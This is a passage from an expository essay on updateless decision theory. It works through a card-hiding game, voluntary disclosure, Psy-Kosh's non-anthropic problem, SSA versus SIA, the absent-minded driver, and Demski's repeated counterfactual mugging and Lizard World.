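The same problem also arises in conversation. To *glomarize* is to answer a question with something like "I can neither confirm nor deny". The LessWrong page *consistent glomarization* gives the example of a witness whom a lawyer asks about an affair in three cities. The witness refuses to answer about New York and Chicago, then says "No" about Miami. The honest denial makes the two refusals look like admissions. To keep the secret, the witness would have had to refuse to answer about Miami too, despite having nothing to hide there. The page therefore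 describes a policy of refusing whenever the questioner should think it likely enough that the person might have had something to hide.

### The comparison with counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant say that the card game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. They don't spell out the correspondence, but it is easy to construct.

| Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|
| The coin lands tails | Alice has a low card |
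| The coin lands heads | Alice has a high card |
| Paying $100 on tails | Hiding a low card, at a cost of 25 cents |
| Receiving $10,000 on heads | Losing 25 cents with a high card instead of $1 |
| Omega predicts the agent's response to tails | Bob works out what Alice would do with a low card |

The match becomes exact if Alice gets an extra dollar whenever she has a high card, whatever she does. This can't change which policy is best. A policy of showing only a low card now earns her nothing in either branch, while hiding both cards costs her 25 cents with a low card and gains her 75 cents with a high one. A counterfactual mugging with a price of 25 cents and a prize of 75 has the same payoffs. Unlike the agent in the mugging when the coin lands heads, Alice also has a choice when her card is high, but showing it always costs her the full dollar, so she has no reason to do it.

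If Alice updates on seeing a low card, she shows it and saves 25 cents. Demski and Garrabrant recommend UDT here because an agent that follows it can keep the card secret. But someone who rejects the prior as a standard once the coin has landed can reject it here for the same reason.

The card game avoids one difficulty with the painting bargain, where the best policy depended on which verdict Omega used on heads. Bob hears nothing from Alice and asks which cards would have led to that, so he doesn't need to imagine a branch that didn't happen and choose an observation to put in it.

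The equivalence with counterfactual mugging is less complete when the prior changes. Let h be the probability of a high card, and suppose Bob knows it. Always hiding her card costs Alice h² dollars on average, while showing it only when it is low costs her h dollars, so hiding is better for every h between 0 and 1. In counterfactual mugging, the agent should refuse to pay if heads is unlikely enough. The problems differ because Omega's price is fixed, while the price of hiding a low card depends on the probability Bob assigns to a high one. For example, if only one card in a hundred is high, hiding a low card costs Alice a hundredth of a cent.

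If Bob's starting estimate stays at ½ whatever Alice believes, the price is again fixed at 25 cents. Alice should then show a low card if she thinks the probability of a high card is below ¼, which is the threshold for a mugging with a price of 25 cents and a prize of 75.

### Why an updating player gives the secret away

Economists have studied similar games as *voluntary disclosure*, in which someone with private information can prove what they know or say nothing. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that if disclosure is free and everyone knows the sender is informed, scepticism about silence causes all the sender's information to come out, a result called *unravelling*. Only the worst type of sender has nothing to gain from disclosing.

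With three cards, Alice's reasons for showing them emerge in steps. The cards are worth 0, ½ and 1, each equally likely, and Bob estimates the value of the one Alice has. In dollars, Alice loses the square of his estimate, and he loses the square of his error. If Bob expects silence whatever the card, he says ½ and Alice loses 25 cents. If she has the 0 card, she can do better by showing it. Once Bob expects that, silence leaves only the cards worth ½ and 1, so his estimate rises to ¾ and silence costs her about 56 cents. She now prefers to show the ½ card too and lose 25 cents. Bob then takes silence to mean she has the 1 card. Alice loses about 42 cents on average, although at each step she lost less by showing her card than she would have by staying silent.

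In the original game, unravelling takes one step. Silence can't be an equilibrium for an updating Alice, because if Bob expected it, she would gain 25 cents by showing a low card. Equilibrium costs her 50 cents on average, whereas committing to silence would cost her only 25. Economists would call the result of committing her *commitment payoff*. An updateless Alice can get it without committing separately, as long as Bob recognises that she is updateless.

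An updating Alice can sometimes keep the secret too. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies what managers choose to tell a market, finds that a disclosure cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. There may also be other equilibria with less disclosure, and these can be better for the manager ex ante. Suppose showing a card costs Alice 40 cents. If Bob expects her to hide low cards, silence costs her only 25 cents, so she hides them. If he expects her to show them, silence costs her a dollar, so she pays the 40 cents. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but Alice loses an average of 25 cents in the first case and 70 in the second.

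*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines more generally when a sender in a single game can reach the commitment payoff just by withholding evidence. In one application, a seller may be able to do this if the buyer can purchase only whole units. Limiting Bob to coarse responses can help Alice in the same way. Suppose Bob must say "high" or "low", Alice loses a dollar if he says "high", and 40% of cards are high. If she always stays silent, Bob's best guess is "low" and she loses nothing. She then has no reason to show a low card, so her silence doesn't reveal a high one. But because hiding a low card no longer costs her anything, the game is no longer a counterfactual mugging.

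### When Bob doesn't know her policy

Demski and Garrabrant write that Alice would want to commit "visibly" before playing. Hiding a low card helps her only by affecting what Bob believes, so a commitment he can't detect doesn't help her.

Suppose Bob gives probability k to Alice being a hider, who never shows her card, and 1 − k to her being a shower, who shows it only when it is low. If she doesn't show her card, he puts the probability that it is high at 1/(1 + k). If k is ½, he says ⅔, and staying silent costs Alice about 44 cents.

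If k is the same whichever kind of player Alice is, she should show low cards. A hider loses 1/(1 + k)² with either card, while a shower loses that amount only with a high one, so showing halves her average loss. This holds even if Bob is certain that she is a hider: showing then costs 12.5 cents on average, and hiding costs 25. An updateless Alice with these beliefs makes the same choice as an updating one, because her policy no longer affects Bob's opinion of her and so cannot influence the other branch.

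Bob doesn't have to read Alice perfectly for hiding to be the better policy. Suppose he starts at even odds on whether she is a hider or a shower, then gets a report that is right 90% of the time about either kind. Silence costs her about 28 cents after a report of "hider" and about 83 cents after a report of "shower". A hider usually gets the "hider" report, so she loses about 33 cents on average. A shower loses about 39 cents on average, even though low cards cost her nothing. Hiding is better if the reports are right more than about 86% of the time.

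This threshold is much higher than in Nesov's bargain, where a small link between the agent's policy and Omega's prediction is enough to justify paying. It also makes it essential to the game that Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If Alice faces a stranger and has no reason to think he can tell what kind of player she is, she should show her low card by the updateless standard too.

### Learning from repeated play

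If Bob can't work out Alice's policy by thinking about her, he may be able to learn it from her record. Suppose they play many rounds, each with a new card, and he is sure that she is either a hider or a shower. A hider is silent in every round and a shower in half of them, so each silent round doubles the odds that she is a hider. If Bob initially gives that a 10% chance, five silent rounds raise it to about 78%, even if he never sees the hidden cards. If she shows a low card even once, he knows she is a shower.

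If the game is repeated, an updating Alice has an ordinary reason to hide low cards. Suppose Bob already expects her to hide them, but would take every later silence to mean a high card if she ever showed a low one. Showing a low card saves her 25 cents this round and costs her an extra 25 cents on average in every later round, so she should hide it if she expects more than one further round. Hiding it benefits her in rounds she still expects to play, so she doesn't need to care about the card she might have drawn this round.

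This reasoning can fail if both players know which round is last. An updating Alice has no reputation to protect in that round, so she shows a low card, and Bob expects it. Her behaviour in the second-to-last round can't change that expectation, so she has no reputation to protect there either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. This backward argument fails if Bob thinks she might be somewho always hides her card, whatever it is, because she can then gain by acting like that person. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which a patient sender can get the commitment payoff if there is some chance that the sender mechanically follows the best disclosure policy.

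What Bob can learn also depends on his data. Suppose he hears only how often Alice has stayed silent, not what she showed. A player who shows only low cards and one who shows only high cards are both silent half the time, but the first player's silence means a high card and the second's means a low one. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) addresses this problem by requiring that observers can statistically distinguish the possible committed types. If they can, and the best strategy meets a further technical requirement, a long-lived player can secure the payoff from the best commitment.

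Alice also has some control over Bob's data if he sees only the cards she chooses to show. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) avoids this by having the receiver learn before play from a sample of certified examples that the sender doesn't control. For Bob, the equivalent would be a record of earlier rounds that listed every card and whether Alice had shown it. A single hidden low card in that record would prove she wasn't a shower. He would learn nothing from a hidden high card, because both kinds of player hide those.

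## When being asked to decide is itself evidence

In the card game, Bob's evidence was Alice's silence, and when choosing her policy, Alice had to consider what he would infer. A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh has no opponent or predictor. All the players want the same thing, and a player's only evidence is that she has been asked to decide. If she updates on this in the ordinary way, she rejects a plan that all the players had good reason to prefer.

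### Ten people and a charity

The LessWrong post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* sets out the puzzle. Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. He makes one person, chosen at random, a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine people deciders if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider but nothing about the others, and every decider then says "yea" or "nay".

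| Deciders' answers | Donation on heads (one decider) | Donation on tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which guarantees $700, over "yea", which has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550.

Now suppose that one of them, Carol, learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was one in ten on heads and nine in ten on tails, so by Bayes' rule

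P(tails | decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

"Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every other decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average.

The post asks which answer is right. It accepts the reply that UDT requires "nay" only if the reply also finds the mistake in the second calculation.

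### Counting the deciders twice

The figure of 0.9 is correct, because over many rounds, nine out of ten people who learn that they are deciders learn it after tails. Carol goes wrong when she multiplies 0.9 by the full $1,000.

We can see this by listing the possible cases. There are twenty, all equally likely: ten on heads, each with a different lone decider, and ten on tails, each with a different person left out. Carol is a decider in one of the heads cases and nine of the tails cases. If all deciders say "yea", those ten cases bring in $9,100, or $910 each. But the other nine people can each claim $9,100 by the same reasoning, which makes $91,000 in all, and the charity receives only $11,000. (These totals are additions to the post.)

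| | "Yea" | "Nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Donations over all twenty cases | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Total if each decider claims the whole donation | $91,000 | $70,000 |
| Total if the deciders split each donation | $11,000 | $14,000 |

The claims add up to too much because nine people each claim the whole of every donation made on tails. Carol's calculation counts the number of deciders twice, once when it makes tails nine times as likely as heads and again when it gives each of the nine full credit for what they did together.

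One commenter on the post repairs the calculation by giving each decider an equal share of the result:

"Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

"Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

So "nay" is better again. The repair works for any numbers. Let n(s) be the number of deciders in branch s, and U(s, a) the donation if they all give answer a. Given that a person is a decider, her probability for s is proportional to P(s) · n(s). Dividing the donation by n(s) cancels the n(s) in that probability and leaves P(s) · U(s, a), the term the group summed over the branches before the toss. Here the shares are a fifth of the ex ante values of $550 and $700, because there are five deciders on average.

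The commenter justifies the division by changing the rules so that the organiser splits the money among the deciders and each passes on her part. The division is harder to interpret under the original rules, where a single "nay" among nine deciders destroys the whole $1,000. Dividing by nine is then only a way to make the individual sums add up to the group's, since a ninth of the money is not the effect of any one decider's answer.

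Another commenter identified a different gap. Someone who argues for "yea" because of the $910 overlooks the rounds in which she is not a decider. In those rounds the coin probably landed heads, so a plan of saying "yea" yields an expected 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. Carol is a decider half the time, so the plan's overall expected value is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550.

This second diagnosis shows that $910 really is the average amount the charity receives under a plan of saying "yea", in the rounds where Carol is a decider. Compared with "nay", the plan earns the charity $210 more on average in those rounds and $510 less in the others. If the ten people reason alike, Carol would give the same answer as a decider that somebody else gives when she isn't one. This is a form of influence across branches that comes from similar reasoning instead of a predictor.

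### Two rules for self-locating belief

The post calls the problem "non-anthropic". *Anthropic reasoning* means drawing conclusions from one's own existence or from one's position among other observers, and its standard puzzles involve copied people or erased memories. Psy-Kosh's ten people are ordinary individuals who receive ordinary news. But as a commenter pointed out, the mathematics is the same as in a version where the coin determines how many copies of one person must decide.

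In puzzles of that kind, people need beliefs about what the world is like and also *self-locating beliefs*, which are about who or where they are in it. There are two main rules for forming self-locating beliefs.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) as reasoning as if one were randomly chosen from all the observers in a suitable reference class. SSA gives a world no extra weight for having many observers, while the *self-indication assumption* (SIA) does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call one version of SIA Generalised Thirding. In this version, the probability of being in a given position is that position's share of the expected number of agents.

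In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, Aaronson works through a case where SSA and SIA disagree. If a coin lands heads, two people exist, one with red hair and one with green. If it lands tails, only a red-haired person exists. Someone who finds that she has red hair wants to know the probability of heads. Under SSA, a person in the heads world had an even chance of being the red-haired one, so the answer is (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. Under SIA, heads and tails each contribute one half to the expected number of red-haired people, so the answer is 1/2.

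In Psy-Kosh's problem, the same ten people exist whichever way the coin lands. After Carol learns that she is a decider, SIA gives tails a probability of 0.9, and so does SSA if the reference class is all ten people. If the class includes only deciders, SSA gives tails 0.5, because there is a decider either way and everyone in the class has heard the same thing.

With a probability of 0.5, Carol can credit herself with the whole group's answer and still get the right result, because she again compares $550 with $700. She has to credit herself with less if she uses 0.9. She could use the shares, or she could count only the effect of her own answer and treat the others' answers as fixed, as a causal agent would.

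| What the other deciders would say | Carol's "yea" | Carol's "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

These values use a probability of 0.9 without counting anything twice. Under them, Carol's best answer is whatever she expects the others to say, so a group that has agreed on either "yea" or "nay" has no reason to switch after updating. Both policies are therefore *ratifiable*, meaning that each is the best choice for an agent that already expects to follow it. The mistake in the original argument was to treat the $910 in the top row as a reason to leave the bottom row.

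### The absent-minded driver

The same double counting can happen when one person decides twice. In a problem the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. With the usual payoffs, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

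The driver can choose at random. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, the ex ante value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted that policy and now finds himself at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so under SIA the probability that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He might use this figure to reconsider the whole policy. If he is at the first exit, a policy of p is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. The weighted average,

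3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who switches to p = 1/3 gets only V(1/3) = 1 on average, so his reconsideration has made him worse off.

He has counted his choice at the second exit twice, once because he may be at the first and reach the second later, and again because he may already be at the second. As in Carol's case, there are two ways to avoid this.

The driver can keep the SIA probabilities and count only what he does at this exit, assuming that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other. Driving on is then worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to change his policy.

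He can instead treat his choice as settling what he does at both exits, and use SSA. He then gives each possible trip the probability it would have had before he set out, given the policy he is considering, and divides that probability equally between the exits he reaches on the trip. The shares for each trip add up to its original probability, so the expected value is 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3 to maximize it.

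The driver should therefore pair causal reasoning with SIA, or evidential reasoning with SSA. He goes wrong when he combines the extra weight from SIA with the wider consequences considered in evidential reasoning.

### "CDT=EDT=UDT" and its corrections

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) proves the causal half of this for a large class of problems. In these problems, the agent responds only to its current observation (memoryless) and affects the world only through its actions (Cartesian). A causal agent with SIA beliefs could then follow any policy that has the highest ex ante value. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld argued that a similar result holds for EDT with SSA.

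Demski combined the two results in 2019 in the slogan "CDT=EDT=UDT". He proposed that with the right self-locating beliefs, an agent that updates would act like an updateless one, whether it reasoned causally or evidentially.

Counterfactual mugging shows why this is attractive. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent and showing the simulation a coin that landed tails. An agent that sees tails may then be the real agent in a world where the coin landed tails, or the simulation in a world where it landed heads. Under SIA these are equally likely. Paying loses $100 in the first case and gains $10,000 in the second, so it is worth $4,950 on average, the same as Nesov's figure from before the toss. (This application of SIA to Nesov's numbers is this report's addition.) So the agent updates on what it sees and still pays, provided it cares about the real agent's money even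 when it is a simulation.

But the equals signs in the slogan are too strong. Taylor had shown that being a CDT+SIA policy is necessary for the highest ex ante value but not sufficient. In the comments on Demski's essay, Dai gave a version of the driver's problem in which leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should never leave. But if his policy is always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and if he drives on just this once, he will leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1. A causal agent therefore keeps the worse policy, and Dai called this reasoning crazy.

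The CDT+SIA condition is only local, meaning that no small change to the policy would improve it. Psy-Kosh's problem has the same feature. If each decider says "yea" with probability x, the ex ante value is

½ [100x + 700(1 − x)] + ½ [1,000x⁹ + 700(1 − x)⁹].

The expected donation has a peak of $700 at x = 0 and a lower peak of $550 at x = 1. It falls in between, to about $202 at x = ½, because mixed answers lose the donation. A group at the lower peak therefore can't reach the higher one through small changes in x that each raise the expected donation.

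Dai proposed ranking the theories instead of equating them. CDT with SIA is the weakest, since it can't even coordinate agents that make the same observation. EDT with SSA can, because it treats one such agent's choice as the choice of all of them. But it holds the responses to other observations fixed, so it can end up with $10 instead of $20 in the coin game that rewards matching answers. Dai thought UDT 1.0 could probably coordinate across different observations, although some cases seem to need UDT 1.1. Demski accepted the correction and added it to his essay.

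### When modified beliefs recover the best policy

Taylor's theorem covers copies of the agent, but a predictor or a twin may resemble the agent without being a copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal agent can still justify the ex ante optimal policy by thinking that it might be the predictor's simulation, or in some sense the twin. They define a policy's ex ante value evidentially, by conditioning on it.

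They begin with cases where simulations explain everything. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time because it simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. The expected number of agents is one and a half, so under SIA the agent has a one in three chance of being a simulation. Taking one box is then worth about $333,000 more to a causal agent than taking both. (The paper gives the probability; the difference in value follows from it.)

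A harder example involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

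F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This formula describes what would happen if, each time Theodora woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea (in fact she runs none), took the majority's action with probability 5/6, and took the other action with probability 1/6. Her two decisions would then involve six simulated Dorotheas, so Dorothea gives herself a probability of 1/7 of being the real one. A causal agent with these beliefs has three ratifiable policies: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. Of all policies, the last has the highest ex ante value and the middle one has the lowest.

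The approach's scope depends on the *dependence function*, which gives the twin's or predictor's behaviour for each policy the agent might have.

| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | An exact simulation model exists, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable in it |
| Continuous | Increasingly accurate simulation models have ratifiable policies that approach the ex ante optimal ones |
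| Differentiable | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under suitable beliefs |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable |

For the differentiable case, the paper introduces *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, which doesn't require the agent to imagine simulations. The agent weights its probability of being the twin according to how the twin's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. By the theorem, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action raises the ex ante value. The best policies are therefore ratifiable, but bad ones can be too, as in Dorothea's case.

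In the negative result, "reasonable" beliefs have to meet two conditions. First, the agent must allow that it might be any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and must think that its action affects what that copy does. Second, it must assign zero probability to being in a position that could never occur. A dependence function is discontinuous if, for instance, a predictor responds quite differently to an agent that is certain to cooperate than to one that almost always does.

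The results also require copies to be able to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which an agent may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the agent and its simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If they can't, an agent that buys a box always picks the same one as its simulation and loses $1, so the best policy is to buy neither. But a real agent that expected its simulation to buy neither would buy a box, because it would see an even chance of getting $3 for $1. This is true whatever its self-locating beliefs, as long as it thinks it might be the real agent.

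When an agent could make several observations, the paper's method treats each one separately and holds the responses to the others fixed, so it doesn't answer Dai's objection about coordination. The theorems show that an agent can often follow the ex ante optimal policy without contradicting its updated beliefs, but they don't give it a way to find that policy. To pick the best of its ratifiable policies, the agent would have to compare their ex ante values.

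### Whether the updateless agent ignores its evidence

An updateless Carol says "nay", just as she would have before the toss. She may seem to have ignored good evidence about the coin.

This has some merit, because her evidence favors tails nine to one and "yea" is the better answer on tails. A commenter on *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* defends her by saying that the real decision-maker is the group of deciders, which learns nothing from being told its role. The group will be told this however the coin lands, so its probability of tails is still 0.5. But Carol is an individual, and she has learned something about the coin.

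A better defence is that she would use the same evidence in other decisions. Another commenter imagines that the organiser gives each decider a rock and lets an outsider open one person's door, then choose for everyone. If that person has a rock, tails has a probability of 0.9 and "yea" is worth $910. If the person has no rock, "yea" is worth $190. The outsider should therefore say "yea" on seeing a rock and "nay" otherwise. If the door is chosen at random, this policy has an ex ante value of $805, so an updateless outsider would follow it too.

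The outsider's evidence about the coin is exactly as strong as Carol's, but their responses take effect in different cases. The outsider's response to a rock takes effect in 90% of tails cases and 10% of heads cases. The deciders' response to "you are a decider" takes effect in every case, because somebody always hears those words. The outsider would be in the deciders' position if a host who knew where the rocks were always opened a door with a rock behind it. The outsider would then learn nothing about the coin from seeing a rock, and should say "nay".

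An updateless Carol can even act on both probabilities at once. Suppose each decider may also buy a ticket, with her own money and for her own benefit, that pays her $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of c dollars, a policy of buying one whenever she is a decider has an ex ante value to her of

0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × 0.1 × c = 0.45 − 0.5c.

She should therefore pay up to 90 cents for the ticket, while still saying "nay" to the organiser. The ticket is an addition to Psy-Kosh's problem. It pays each decider separately, so nine winning tickets are worth nine times as much as one, whereas the charity receives its $1,000 only once.

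It is disputed whether 0.9 is then what Carol believes or only the right number for one kind of bet. Armstrong (2011) develops an *anthropic decision theory* that settles such cases by fully specifying the decision, including how the agents' choices are linked, rather than by first finding the correct self-locating probability. He presents it as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by contrast, argues that SIA, and SSA with a broad reference class, have their own justifications as rules of belief, and that working poorly with EDT is no reason to reject them.

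That second view is plausible for Psy-Kosh's problem, where 0.9 follows from ordinary facts about how the organiser picks deciders. It is harder to apply to Dorothea. If Theodora's behaviour comes from three simulations each time, Dorothea's probability of being the real twin is 1/7. But the same behaviour could come from four simulations each time, one of which has no effect, and the probability would then be 1/9. Cooper and colleagues note that there are infinitely many such models, all with the same ratifiable policies. If nothing in the world distinguishes 1/7 from 1/9, it is doubtful that either describes where Dorothea is.

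An evidential agent that keeps a 0.9 probability of tails and treats its own answer as a sign of everyone else's will say "yea". It can defend this as it would defend refusing to pay Omega, by saying that it no longer cares about the rounds in which it isn't a decider. But that position is more awkward here, because the people who decide in those rounds want exactly what this agent wants and reach "yea" by the same argument. A lone decider on heads finds the argument just as convincing as nine deciders do on tails, so a group that accepts it says "yea" every time and gives up an average of $150 per round.

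## Paying on the same coin toss every week

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 once to benefit itself in a branch that it knows didn't happen. Abram Demski asks in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) how long it should keep paying. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks for $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid the real agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent pays.

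Each payment has an ex ante value of $4,950, as in Nesov's original problem. Demski assumes that money has linear value and that the agent discounts later weeks, so that the total is finite. If a dollar next week is worth d dollars today, with d below 1, a policy of paying in week t adds

dᵗ⁻¹ × $4,950

to the ex ante value. Every term is positive, so the best policy is to pay every week. With d = 0.999, this policy is worth $4.95 million. (The discount rate and the other calculations in this section are additions to the sources, except where a source is named for them.) After a hundred weeks, the agent has lost $10,000, but an agent that judges by its original prior sees the same bargain ahead of it as in the first week.

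Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. But the agent learned in the first week that the coin had landed tails and has learned nothing relevant since. One commenter therefore asks why repetition should matter more than higher stakes, and another compares the case to a single mugging with a recurring payment. A third would keep paying. Over fifty years of weekly visits, the agent would pay $260,000 if the coin landed tails and receive $26 million if it landed heads.

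Part of the discomfort may come from risk. If Omega tossed a fresh coin each week for a hundred weeks, an agent that always pays would lose money overall only if all hundred tosses landed tails. With a single toss, it loses $10,000 half the time. The ex ante value is $495,000 in both cases, so an agent with linear utility would be indifferent between them, but most people wouldn't be.

### A digit of π instead of a coin

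For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. If the prior gives each value of the digit a probability of one half, the calculation doesn't change. But the branch in which Omega pays out is now mathematically impossible, and Demski asks whether it would keep seeming real week after week.

One commenter would always pay on the coin and never on the digit, because a different digit would conflict with other things the agent knows. Another recommends relying on the prior for physics but learning about logic. This is close to the rule from the discussion of the unreliable calculator, under which an agent updates on its own computations but not on what it observes.

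As with the proof in the calculator puzzle, the agent's behavior depends on whether it works out the digit before or after it compares policies. Two agents with the same abilities and the same initial ignorance could therefore behave differently forever because one did its arithmetic earlier.

### Lizard World

Demski later agreed in the comments that the weekly payment example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition. He thinks his other example, Lizard World, is stronger.

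Thought experiments supply the agent with a suitable prior, but a real agent would have to learn that it was facing Omega and that Omega was reliable. To learn about many possible worlds, it would need a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program can generate. The claim that an updateless agent pays Omega then depends on nothing else in this prior affecting what the agent should do when Omega asks.

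Suppose the prior assigns probability one half to Earth, where the agent will face a single counterfactual mugging, and one half to Lizard World. The lizards like agents that update, so they give the agent a reward worth R dollars if its policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth.

| Policy on Earth | Value on Earth | Value in Lizard World | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
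| Refuse | $0 | R | R/2 |

If R is more than $4,950, the agent should refuse on Earth. It can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, but this makes no difference, because the lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse when they see exactly that. An updating agent would also refuse, but only because it has ruled out heads. Lizards could do more damage if they instead rewarded agents for throwing away $1,000 on Earth, since an updateless agent with this prior would do so whenever the reward was more than $1,000.

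A lower probability for Lizard World helps only if the reward there is limited. If the probability is one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion to stop the agent from paying Omega.

A commenter objected that any Bayesian agent can have this kind of trouble. For example, it might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that updateless agents have this problem too, and that the lizards are an additional problem that is harder to deal with. The cases differ because nothing the agent sees on Earth counts against the god, whereas it has already ruled out Lizard World by looking around. An updating agent would therefore stop caring about Lizard World.

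Another commenter pointed out that the prior may also contain anti-lizards, which punish whatever the lizards reward. As with Nesov's Omega and No-mega, the two could cancel out. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case when he wrote that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably not learn. He still expected that, in many situations, other possibilities would influence such an agent more than what it knows about its own branch. The lizards and anti-lizards would have to cancel almost exactly to prevent this. If each offers or takes away $1 billion and Earth has a probability close to one, a difference of five in a million between their probabilities is enough to make the agent refuse Omega.

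### When an updateless agent uses its evidence

An updateless agent can learn from experience if the influence between branches depends on the same experience. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) using a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Omega asks for $10 if that toss lands one way and may pay $100 if it lands the other.

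In Version A, Omega decides whether to pay based on what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. The agent should estimate the coin's bias from the demonstration and pay unless the probability of being asked is above 10/11. For example, if all ten demonstration tosses land on the side where Omega asks for payment, the probability that the next one does too is 11/12. Paying would lose 83 cents on average, so the agent should refuse.

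In Version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The final toss is fair when averaged over all the possible biases, so the agent should pay no matter what the demonstration shows. It still pays after seeing ten tosses land on the side where Omega asks for money, even though it is then fairly sure to lose $10.

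The painting bargain had the same structure, since the agent could act on the appraiser's verdict only if Omega also used that verdict in its prediction. The lizards resemble the Omega in Version B because they care what the agent would do on Earth, even though the agent in their branch has no evidence of being on Earth.

Demski and colleagues generalise the point to cases where an updateless agent's choice in one branch has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the branches and on the expected utility in the others. The agent then acts in that branch as if it had updated. In the umbrella example, those effects were exactly zero. A broad prior is therefore a problem, because even a very small probability of a very large effect in another branch may not be negligible.

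### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two conditions that an agent might meet if it is to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the probabilities it would reach by updating on what it actually observes.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

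*Eventual Learning* requires the agent to follow UDT at each time t with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

Learning-UDT covers P₀ as well as the later probabilities, so an agent can satisfy it only if the same choices are eventually best under all of them. In the weekly payment problem, always paying is best under P₀, but always refusing is best under P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails. No agent can do both, so none can satisfy Learning-UDT in this problem. The condition therefore restricts priors and problems, excluding any in which an old coin toss matters for ever.

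Under Eventual Learning, the agent pays for a while and then stops. Suppose f(t) is t/100, rounded down. For the first 99 weeks, the agent uses P₀ and pays. In week 100, it switches to P₁, which gives heads a probability of zero, and it never pays again. It has lost $9,900 on tails, and it would have received $990,000 on heads.

The same agent would keep paying if Omega tossed a fresh coin each week. By week 1,000, it has updated on the first ten weeks but not on this week's toss, so it still gives heads a probability of one half. Demski wants the agent to learn how Omega behaves from old observations while remaining updateless about new ones. The condition alone doesn't guarantee this, because it also allows f(t) = t, and an agent with that rule updates on everything immediately and never pays.

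Eventual Learning deals with Lizard World in the same way. Once the agent has updated on being on Earth, the lizards no longer affect its decisions.

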